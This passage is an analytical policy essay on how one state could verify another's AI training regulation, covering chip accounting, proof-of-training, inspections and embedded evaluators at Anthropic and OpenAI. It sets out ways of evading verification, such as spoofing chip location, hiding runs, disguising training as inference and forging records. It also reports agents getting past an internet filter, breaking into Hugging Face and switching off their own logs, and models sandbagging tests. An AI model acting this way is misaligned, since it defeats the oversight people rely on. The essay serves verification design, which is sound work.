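If State B omits 1% of its chips from the declaration, those 2,000 chips can perform 2.5e25 FLOP in a year. State A therefore needs a reliable chip count before it considers utilisation.

A chip registry would give each advanced chip a unique number and record its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to nuclear material accounting and calls it practical because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples instead of every chip, using cameras to show whether chips leave a building, and exempting owners of small quantities.

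Chips that companies bought before the registry existed are a bigger problem. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects tracking new production to be much easier than finding these chips. Smugglers have moved some without leaving a formal record, and governments may refuse to list chips in military data centres. A government that expects an agreement may also stockpile chips.

Timing a chip's replies could help to prove where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone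 who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Inspectors would still need to visit some data centres and count the chips.

### Estimating what the chips did

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the chips' total work with the declared work.

One is to count chip-hours. The number of chip-hours that a declared run explains is its size divided by what one chip does in an hour:

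3.5e25 ÷ (3.6e18 × 0.40) ≈ 24 million chip-hours

Application 27 is for a run of 3.5e25 FLOP on 20,000 chips. Suppose the developer's engineers have secretly raised utilisation from 40% to 55%. The run then needs fewer than 18 million chip-hours. In the hours left over, the same chips can perform another 1.3e25 FLOP, which is enough for the developer to hide a covered run inside the approved one.

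State A could prevent this by assuming 55% from the start. But then an honest developer that reaches only 40% could explain just 73% of its chip-hours, and would appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying side could help such a developer become more efficient, though they recognise that this means giving technology to a rival. They add that the help would be limited, since developers already commonly reach about 50% in training.

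State A could also estimate the number of operations from electricity use, by multiplying the energy the chips consume by the operations they perform per unit of energy. Ordinary meters can measure the energy, but the operations per unit vary with the type of calculation, the temperature and the age of the chips. Training software also often repeats a calculation instead of storing the result, so an honest run can involve more operations than its official size suggests. The states could limit this repetition, but that would make training substantially less efficient. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) thought that a data centre's total electricity use might reveal only large violations.

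The remaining method is workload classification, in which software looks for patterns in power use and network traffic. Training and inference usually produce different patterns, so the software can often tell them apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a study in which such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody in that study was trying to fool the software, and the paper found no systematic test in which anyone was. Even without deception, mistaking 5% of State B's inference for training would falsely flag 3.5e25 FLOP as training. A developer might also find a way to finish a declared job in fewer hours while imitating its normal power use, and use the remaining hours for something else.

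State A should probably use all three. For example, a developer that improves its utilisation may change its pattern of power use, which can reveal the improvement even when chip-hours don't.

### Hardware that keeps records

These estimates would be more precise if State A could monitor the machines directly. Baker and colleagues divide the possible evidence into six layers, each meant to verify compliance on its own. Three use equipment: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

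Security features in the chips could provide the most detail, because a chip can sign a record of the code it loaded. If the record also contained the approval number, State A could match each job to an entry in the regulator's declaration.

But chip makers designed these features to protect customers from hackers, not State A from the chips' owner. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own version of the technology and that of its competitor, AMD. When *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* appeared in April 2026, the version on leading AI chips also did not support jobs spread across many chips, as all large training runs are. Replacing all of State B's chips with more secure ones would cost about $6 billion at $30,000 each.

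Network monitors, or taps, avoid this problem because they are separate devices. A tap copies a random sample of the data passing between servers so that trusted software can compare it with the declared job. The software can read the data only if the developer leaves it unencrypted or shares the key. The most thorough taps would also have to sit between individual chips, where manufacturers would need to redesign the equipment. State B would worry that a tap might contain spying equipment, so Baker and colleagues propose that both states use the same simple, published design and take some taps apart to check them.

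Sensors are simpler. The developer could install one per rack of servers, or one per chip for greater precision. They can show how hard the chips worked but not whether they were training the declared model, so State A would have to pair the sensors with another check on the declared run.

### Repeating part of a training run

State A can check a declared run by repeating part of it. During training, a developer regularly saves snapshots of the model. State A picks two consecutive snapshots at random and repeats the training between them, starting from the earlier one and using the declared code and data. If the declaration is true, the result should be very close to the later snapshot.

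Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of this method for regulators in 2023. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, built-in software on each chip would save and hash snapshots, and inspectors would compare the logs from a sample of chips with the developer's training record. They would do this in a neutral data centre because a cryptographic proof that kept the model secret would need too much computation. Shavit left the design of secure and efficient protocols to future work.

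The fewer chips the secret run used, the more chips inspectors must sample. A run of 1e25 FLOP could occupy 800 chips for a year. If each chip keeps its log, inspectors need to check about 575 of the 200,000 chips at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 800. If the developer used 5,000 chips for 58 days instead, checking 91 chips would be enough.

Repeating part of the training also helps State A detect exaggerated declarations. Suppose the developer declared 3.5e25 FLOP for application 27 but spent only 2.5e25 on it and used the other 1e25 for a secret model. It would then have to invent about 29% of the training record. If an invented stretch always fails the test, State A has a 99% chance of catching the developer by repeating 14 random stretches. If the record has 1,000 stretches, this would take 1,000 H100s about two weeks. State A learns much more for its effort this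 way than from the annual balance, because it no longer has to guess the utilisation.

An invented stretch of a training record may pass inspection. A developer could join the records of two genuine runs, so that every stretch is real except the one at the join. It could also write code that copies the expected answer from the data instead of learning it, or add useless calculations to make the run look larger. Baker and colleagues list defences against such attacks. State A can require a random starting point and a random order for the data, look for sudden jumps between snapshots, and test whether the model remembers the data it has just seen. Researchers have tested some of these defences against known attacks, but only in limited experiments, and nobody has proved that they would stop a new one.

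Data order is a particular difficulty in reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason and to act as agents. The model often generates its own data as it learns, so nobody can shuffle that data beforehand. The method is therefore least certain for a kind of training that will probably matter a great deal for successor models.

### What is ready

Two papers by Samar Ansari rate how close such methods are to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* covers twenty methods, mostly for training. *Beyond Training* (2026) covers twenty more for inference, which matter here because State A has to check the 0.7e27 FLOP that State B declares as inference.

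| Method | Rating in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Ready |
| Power monitoring | Ready for rough checks; near-term for identifying AI training |
| Workload classification | Ready where the operator cooperates; near-term where it may cheat |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Chip location by signal delay | Near-term |
| Counters on the chip that add up its operations | Needs research |
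| Proof of training from snapshots | Needs research |
| Counts of the text that a model processes and produces | Ready |
| Signed hardware certificates for each output of a model | Needs research |

The ratings for counts of text and for certificates come from *Beyond Training*, and the other ratings come from the earlier paper. "Ready" is generous for some of these methods, because in *Beyond Training* it means that a major company already uses the underlying technology commercially, not that the method would defeat a cheat. Ansari found none of the twenty inference methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the opponent State A has to worry about. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the inference methods and agreed on five.

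On-chip counters would solve much of the utilisation problem, but they are among the slowest measures to arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have them. If work began in early 2027, State A could start relying on them between 2032 and 2035. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about adding a secure processor to existing chips, and thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

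An agreement signed soon would have to rely on chip counts, cloud records, power meters and site visits. With these, State A could expect to notice a developer that used 20,000 chips on an unapproved model for two months, but would have little chance of noticing one that used 800 chips for a year.

### Which claims the account supports

Compute accounting gives State A evidence for three of the five claims. It most directly tests whether developers submitted every covered run, because an unsubmitted run must use chip time that the account attributes to something else.

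Compute accounting can also test whether the developer carried out the run that the regulator approved. The run in Application 27 should occupy 20,000 chips for about 51 days. If those chips keep training for 80 days at the same speed, the run will have used 5.5e25 FLOP instead of 3.5e25. The chips should also go idle at the two points where the regulator ordered the developer to repeat a safety test. Scher and Thiergart's estimate for 5,000 chips implies that the run draws about 24 megawatts, so a power meter should show both stops.

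The account can similarly support the claim that refused runs did not happen. A developer will use the chips it had set aside for a refused run for something else, and it has to declare that use.

State A cannot tell from this accounting whether anyone examined the application. If the regulator had approved application 27 without opening the file, the same chips would have done the same work for the same 51 days, and the compute used would still have matched the approval. Power readings also don't show whether the regulator asked for 200 trials or accepted 50, or whether a minister phoned the regulator about the application.

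The compute account also captures little of what makes the training AI-driven. Application 27 allowed 500 AI agents to propose experiments, with a person approving each batch. The agents' own computation is inference, which may take place in a different building from the training. If the person stopped checking and approved every batch automatically, the number of operations might not change.

### Training that the account can miss

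State A can subtract declared uses only from the capacity it knows about. If the other state leaves a data centre out of its declaration, the account omits both the site's capacity and its use, so it still balances. State A must rely on intelligence agencies to find such sites.

Distributed training also makes it harder to watch chips at declared sites. Developers normally put the chips for a large run close together because the chips exchange data constantly, but newer methods need much less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers on different continents. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If State B spread 800 chips over thirty data centres, it would have to hide only about 27 in each. It is unclear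 whether distributed methods can produce models as good as the best ones, but a state that wanted secrecy might accept a slower run.

Training can also look like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training software then adjusts the model according to the results. Making the attempts is inference, and a developer could record it as such. If a tenth of State B's declared inference were part of a secret training run, that would be 7e25 FLOP, seven times the threshold. The agreement should therefore count computation that produces training data as training.

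Customers' bills offer a partial check on claimed inference, since a company that has answered billions of questions should have been paid for many of them. But no outside customer is billed for the AI agents that a developer uses internally. As these agents take over more of the research, a growing share of State B's inference will be work that only the developer can vouch for.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre claiming to do only inference could connect its chips in groups of, say, 128, with a fast network inside each group and a very slow one between groups. The slow network could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger quantities of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Advances in distributed training weaken this idea too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research that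 cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training by a factor of about 100.

Small experiments also limit what compute accounting can verify, because important innovations can take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop each of 36 innovations later used to train Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of them. The 2017 experiments behind the Transformer, the design that almost all large language models use, took about 4e19 FLOP on hardware less than a tenth as fast as one H100. State B's declared small experiments total 3e26 FLOP, enough to repeat that work 7.5 million times.

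These figures probably understate how much computation the innovations required. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures and much of the later testing on larger models. He also left out the methods that leading American companies keep secret. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, that amount grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the median in 2028 would be 1e24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which is still only a tenth of State B's computation threshold.

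AI systems could therefore do much of the research for a successor in experiments that never require a review, and compute accounting could not distinguish these from other small jobs. Training the successor is easier to detect. Barnett says in his 2026 paper that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, though only a few to run. But small experiments can make training harder to detect by reducing the computation it needs. The estimates he cites suggest that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, State B would have to cut its threshold to about 3.3e24 FLOP after one year to catch equally capable models. The remainder of 1.2e26 FLOP could then hide 36 covered runs instead of twelve.

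### Keeping a stopped run stopped

Suppose State B's regulator halts the training run under application 27 at 2e25 FLOP because the AI agents failed the repeated safety test. State A wants to confirm that the developer stopped and did not restart the run later.

The simplest proof is to switch the chips off. Barnett describes this as a last resort for governments that don't trust any other monitoring. Inspectors from rival states would confirm that the hardware is unpowered or disconnected. Baker and colleagues would also let a verifier demand a temporary shutdown in extreme cases, while it investigates a suspected violation. At $2 per chip-hour, idling all of State B's chips would waste almost $10 million of computing time a day, and idling the 20,000 in application 27 would waste almost $1 million.

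A cheaper arrangement would let the developer use the 20,000 chips for other declared work, and State A would rerun some of that work in the neutral data centre. To know which model had stopped training and what work had replaced it, State A would need a hash of the last snapshot from the day of the halt, and the power and job records for those chips before and after the halt.

Neither arrangement removes the half-trained model. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. The developer could also use the half-trained model straight away, on a few chips. A regulator therefore has a good reason to require safety tests early in a run.

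State A's realistic aim is to confirm that nobody trains the model further. The run in Application 27 still needs 1.5e25 FLOP. The original 20,000 chips could finish it in 22 days, but State A would probably notice. 1,000 chips in other buildings would take about 14 months, and State A might well miss that. If the developer later announced a new model, State A could ask for its full training record and check that it did not start from the stopped run's snapshot.

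OpenAI paused or delayed training twice in 2026 without an order from a regulator. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

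The second pause was broader. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI, reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as inference in which they used tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

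An outsider could have confirmed very little of this by monitoring the chips. The run that OpenAI held back in August had not begun, so it had left no trace. OpenAI could have replaced the reinforcement learning it paused with other training on the same machines, with no visible change in power use. The September pause should have freed more chips, but OpenAI could still run other models, and could run its best ones without tools. A data centre's activity would therefore have been weak evidence of whether OpenAI had kept its word, since permitted work could keep the site busy and a drop in customer demand could make it quiet.

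The evidence State A would want probably existed. OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity, so the cloud companies should have records of how many chips it used and when. OpenAI would have had its own job logs and the last snapshot of the stopped run. An outsider who collected hashes of these on 20 September could have checked later whether training had resumed from that snapshot on the same chips. Earlier that month, OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators with access to the job logs could make this check without waiting for an international agreement, though State A would still have to decide whether to trust them.

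## Inspecting the regulator, the developer and the data centre

State B's review files are at the regulator's office, the records that could contradict them are at the developer, and the chips are in a data centre. State A's inspectors should visit all three. A false file is easy to write, but it is much harder to make the developer's records and the machines match it.

### At the regulator's office

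State B committed to each of its 40 files on the day of the decision, so nobody can rewrite one after the inspector chooses it. A purely random draw of ten would include any particular file only a quarter of the time. She would do better to take the files for the five runs that look most dangerous in the declaration, such as those that gave AI agents the most freedom, and draw five more at random from the other 35. With the random draw, State B can't count on a dull description to hide an important run. Rolling dice in front of both sides would settle any argument about the draw.

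She should then read each file in both directions, as financial auditors do with a company's accounts. Auditors "vouch" an entry by going back from the accounts to the invoice, which tests whether the entry is true. They "trace" an invoice forward to the accounts, which tests whether the accounts left anything out. In the file for application 27, she could vouch the conclusion that the AI agents no longer switch off their logs by checking that it rests on a test of 200 trials, with raw output from the developer's machines and a date before the decision. She could trace the four early failures forward to the reviewers' questions, the repair, the second test and the conditions.

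A perfunctory review may well pass the first check, because staff can attach a source to a conclusion they copied. Tracing is harder to pass, because if the reviewers never noticed a bad result, inspectors will find no record of a response to it.

The inspector can also examine the regulator's document system, since many such systems record who opened a document and when. If three reviewers claim 410 hours on application 27 but opened the test results only once, for six minutes, she should ask them why before accusing anyone, because they may have printed the results.

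The inspector should interview the reviewers separately on the same day and ask each of them what worried them most and which result would have made them refuse. People who worked on a case together usually agree on the main facts and differ on the details, so identical answers suggest that they rehearsed. She could also ask why the team dropped a test that it never considered, because somebody who had done the work would correct her.

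Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent because it gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. The convention also lets host-state officials sit in and object to questions, though inspectors can note a refusal in their report. Interviews with an official present can still expose a reviewer who never read the file, but the official can easily discourage a reviewer from mentioning that a minister overruled her. State A should therefore ask for private interviews with every reviewer, all of the same length, so that nobody in State B can work out who revealed something. State B would have to exempt these interviews from its secrecy laws, which it may refuse to do.

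The inspector also needs to know whether the regulator could refuse a run if it wanted to:

| What to check | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers | Payroll and timesheets | Claimed review hours exceed the hours worked |
| Skills | Career histories and a practical task | Nobody can repeat a developer's test |
| Budget | Accounts | No money for tests, or income that depends on approvals |
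| Power to refuse | Statute and court rulings | An application counts as approved if a deadline passes |
| Who can overrule | Ministers' legal powers, terms of appointment | A minister can reverse a decision in private or dismiss the head at will |

For the practical task, she could ask two reviewers to run a short safety test on a public model while she watches. The regulator's budget matters because large tests are expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, using 1,000 H100s for two weeks costs about $670,000, and a regulator that can't afford this has to accept the developer's results. She should also find out where former reviewers now work. If most of them joined companies they used to review, current reviewers may hope to do the same.

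Some governments let ministers overrule officials, and a review can still be genuine if they do so openly. When a British minister wants to spend money in a way that a department's most senior official considers improper or poor value, the official can demand the instruction in writing, and the government normally publishes it. State B could require the same for any order to approve a training run. A minister could still give the order privately by telephone, but the reviewers could lawfully insist on having it in writing, and the inspector could ask each of them whether they had ever received an unwritten order.

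These checks establish whether the regulator is capable of genuine review. The FAA would have passed most of them in 2018, so the inspector still needs the files to see whether genuine review took place.

### At the developer

When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, wrote answers to its questions and let it interview key employees. The inspector would want all three kinds of evidence from State B's developers. She should trust the existing documents most, since the developers didn't write them for her inspection.

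Her main task is to look for each figure in the regulator's copy of an application in the developer's own systems. A developer can mislead a regulator with real figures by repeating a test and reporting only the best result. If its agents switch off their logging in 2% of trials, a developer that runs five batches of 50 trials has about a 90% chance of at least one batch with no failures. With five batches of 200, the chance is about 8%. She should therefore use the job records to list every time anyone ran the test, and check whether the regulator heard about all of them.

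Wasil and colleagues also propose that inspectors check whether a developer runs the code it was authorised to run and maintains the safeguards it promised. They expect a developer that cheats to hide code or to finish the work in an organisation not registered as an AI developer. User accounts on the training cluster could reveal the use of another organisation if some belong to people the developer does not employ.

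Employees may know about such things, but they need to feel safe saying so. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, violating its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right about the dismissals, that fear would make an inspector's interviews less useful. An agreement between State A and State B should forbid retaliation, and inspectors should check a year later whether the people they interviewed still have their jobs.

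### Telling whether AI systems ran the work

State B's law covers only AI-driven training, so a developer can escape review by claiming that people ran the project. The inspector can't disprove that claim by counting chips, and has to use four kinds of record to establish who did the work.

Agent logs list the commands each AI agent gave, the files it changed and the experiments it started. They are the most direct evidence unless the agents could edit them, which was the problem in application 27. She can compare them with the cluster's job records, which show the account that launched each experiment.

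Code authorship is easy to count, but the count is easy to misinterpret. The developer's software archive records who submitted each change, but an engineer can submit AI-written code under her own name. If she submitted four thousand lines in ten minutes, that would be a clue that an AI system wrote them. Even an accurate count can exaggerate the AI's role, because people may have decided what the code should do.

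The amount of inference that a developer uses for research indicates roughly how much of the research AI is doing. Suppose that each of the 500 agents in application 27 occupies eight chips. Over 51 days they would use 4.9 million chip-hours, about a fifth as much as the training itself, and work 612,000 hours. Twelve human researchers working eight hours a day would work about 4,900 hours in that time, or one for every 125 agent-hours, so the developer could hardly call the project human-led.

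Scher suggests separating AI research from other inference with software that screens users' requests to AI models and the models' outputs. Companies already screen for forbidden uses, so he thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to an outsider that the screening covers everything would be much harder, and a user or a model could disguise the research.

The most important question is whether a person or the AI system chose the experiments, and the records may be misleading. Application 27 requires a person to approve each batch. If the agents propose fifteen batches a day and an employee approves each within a minute, without changing any, the AI system is choosing the experiments. The inspector can look for this rubber-stamping as she would at the regulator, by checking how often the employee rejected or altered a proposal and asking him to explain a few that he accepted.

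Suppose she samples 100 research decisions and finds that AI systems made 60 of them. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. That range barely supports a finding that AI systems did "most" of the work. With 400 decisions, the margin would shrink to about five points.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an early attempt at such a measure. It found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. February's figure was under 1%, which suggests that the models seldom rated human-led work as AI-led at the time, but they could still have missed some AI-led work. If they missed three in ten of the tasks that Claude led, the true figure for August would be about 37%.

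State A could test such ratings by having people from both states rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's answers. Anthropic published its figure voluntarily, and a high number may make its products look better. These tests would be more important under an agreement in which a high number triggered a review, because the developer would then want a low number and would choose the model that did the rating.

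### At the data centre

The compute account is reliable only if its figures are accurate, so the inspector visits the data centre to check them. Wasil and colleagues say she could examine evidence including the chips' identity numbers and activity logs, the training records and any signs of tampering. She would compare a random sample of chips with the declared inventory. Then she would inspect the seals on the cabinets, much as IAEA inspectors check seals on nuclear material.

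Comparing the work with the approvals takes longer. The inspector might pick 2.15 in the morning on 9 March and ask what a particular row of machines was doing. The job record should give an approval number or describe a permitted use. The power readings from that minute and State B's sealed calendar of covered runs should both be consistent with that record. Wasil and colleagues warn that a cheat may falsify the logs, but it would have to falsify several sets of records consistently without knowing which minute the inspector would choose.

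New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty, shows how much states can verify with a small number of visits. Each side was allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at other sites. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the visits stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

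Suppose State A had 18 visits a year and used nine of them on State B's thirty data centres. If a developer ran an unapproved job at one site for two months, there would be only about a 5% chance of a random visit to that site during the job. Later visits would miss the job itself, because a training run ends, unlike missiles, which stay at their base. State A's visits would therefore deter cheating mainly because inspectors could still examine the records months later.

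Inspectors could also stay on site full-time. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident inspector at one of State B's developers could attend meetings, notice a change of plan the same week and get to know who does what. She could also grow too friendly with her hosts, which is why the commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. Resident inspectors can also miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had resident inspectors throughout, acid leaked for years and ate most of the way through the reactor's steel lid before workers making repairs found the hole in 2002.

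### Evaluators inside the AI companies

AI companies have started a voluntary version of resident inspection. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Six days later Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The choice was awkward because Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they have other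 significant business with.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is closer to what Amodei had promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to in public. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs permission to publish.

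OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how models behave, and Goodfire, which examines models' internal workings. The plans bear directly on successor training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group will investigate whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or on their successors.

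The terms are much tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Some of the differences are:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
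| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions; nothing about models used only internally |

Critics focused on OpenAI's control over interviews. OpenAI must approve in advance any employee Apollo Research interviews, and no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the arrangement broke Altman's promise. He also quotes a rule that Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

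State A could accept some of these terms, such as letting the host vet inspectors. OpenAI vets the individuals on Transluce's team, and New START likewise let each side reject inspectors whom the other proposed. Letting the host choose the witnesses would be much worse than letting it reject some of them. State A could not accept the ban on publishing results about internal models if it also stopped inspectors from reporting to their own government, because a model that is training its successor may never be released.

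Inspectors would also be short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site in total to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. An inspector with one week for ten review files and the records behind them would soon have to choose between doing the same and leaving material unexamined.

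### Repeating the regulator's tests

If State A's inspectors doubt a file, they can repeat the assessment behind it. They re-run a sample of the safety tests that State B's regulator relied on, then compare their scores and conclusions with the regulator's.

Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: making sure the test uses the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. Confidential computing could help with the first two. It relies on a protected area inside a chip, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the chip's owner should not be able to read. In the neutral data centre that both states have inspected, a test could go like this:

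1. The developer delivers the model in encrypted form.
2. Both states examine the testing software and record its hash.
3. The protected area loads the software and signs a statement of exactly which code it loaded.
4. The developer checks the statement and only then releases the key, so that the chip decrypts the model inside the protected area.
5. The software checks that the model's hash matches the version the regulator tested, runs the test and releases the score.

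A score between 0 and 200 contains less than eight bits of information, while a large model can fill a terabyte, so State A would learn very little about the model from the score. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, so the security of the building matters too. Guards from both sides would control the doors. The states could also buy more machines than they need, and each could take some away at random to check for hidden changes.

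State B will want to inspect any software that interacts with its developer's model, but if the developer sees State A's test questions beforehand, it can train the model to pass. State A could show State B the software, keep the questions secret and hand over a hash of them. After the test, it would reveal some of the questions to prove that they were legitimate.

State A should not expect its scores to match the regulator's exactly. Suppose the regulator's file records no failures in 200 trials and State A finds three in another 200. If nothing had changed between the tests, all three would fall in State A's half about one time in eight, so the difference could easily be luck. If State A found twelve, the chance of all of them falling in its half would be about one in 5,000, so either the regulator's figure was false or the two sides had tested different things.

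Comparing conclusions is harder. State A's experts should write down their own decision on a run before they read the regulator's. Even then, agreement on easy cases would prove little. If 38 of the 40 runs were plainly safe, a regulator that approved everything unread would agree with the experts 95% of the time, so State A would learn more from the two difficult runs.

Even a close match can mislead, because the model may affect the result. It may "sandbag", which means deliberately doing worse than it can, for example to hide a dangerous skill. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, in joint work with OpenAI, has found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A model that fooled State B's regulator would probably fool State A too, so two matching scores may both be wrong for the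 same reason. Scher therefore treats measured performance as a reason to investigate further, never as proof.

State A can look beyond the tests. Transluce is to see the raw chains of thought of OpenAI's models, the working that a model writes out before it answers, which sometimes reveals that the model suspects a test. Records of real use are better still, because the 500 agents in application 27 took thousands of actions when nobody was testing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that they also depend on how well the company monitors the model. An inspector would need access to the developer's systems to judge those risks or the monitoring, and a neutral data centre can't provide that access.

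### What inspectors could carry home

State B's fear of exposing its developers' secrets applies to all these visits, because inspectors go home knowing what they have read. Supporters of inspection have offered three main replies: managed access, automated review and neutral inspectors.

Managed access means letting inspectors in under rules that protect unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and inspectors can choose at random which buildings to enter. This would work well in a data centre, where the inspector needs to see the machines but not the code. It works less well at the developer. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that a company's intellectual property is often relevant to the risks of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent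 chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, because it fears leaks from evaluators who may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. State B could make a similar promise, but State A would have to trust State B to decide what was needed. State A could ask for a random tenth of the blacked-out passages to go to a neutral reader, who would report whether State B had a good reason to hide them.

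The second reply is to have software inspect the confidential material. Scher proposes that an AI system examine a developer's code, experiment logs and documents, and report only possible violations to the inspectors. The same system could compare the regulator's files with the developer's records and report any test result that the regulator never received. It would work faster than a team of people and could stay on site.

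Scher doubts that inspectors could easily confirm that the reviewing system examined everything. The system might also miss violations, be tricked or even sabotage the verification. A developer could hide instructions to the reviewer in its own code. The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of how good AI agents' analysis is now. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that it was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". State A could plant known violations and see how many the software finds. False alarms would still be a problem. If a developer makes 2,000 code changes a day and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, somebody has to look at 20 pieces of secret code every day.

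The inspector could come from a neutral country that is not racing to build the best models, so she would have less use for the secrets. But few countries outside the US and China employ many people who have trained the largest models, so she may not be skilled enough. If she is, developers in State A may want to hire her, and its intelligence service will certainly be interested in her. A ban on working for any developer for two years after an inspection would help, since training methods go out of date quickly. OpenAI's rules for its evaluators already include cooling-off periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the business they assess or depend on it financially. State A and State B could each pay half of the inspectors' budget several years in advance, so that neither could punish an unwelcome report by cutting it.

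None of these arrangements alone would both protect State B's secrets and satisfy State A, but the two states could combine them. State A's own staff could count chips, interview the regulator's reviewers and check its budget and legal powers, which would reveal little about how a model works. Neutral inspectors could read the technical parts of the files and follow up the software's alarms inside State B. They would give State A a verdict on each file, so State A would have to rely on their judgement about the evidence it most wanted to see.

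## Testing whether the regulator can refuse

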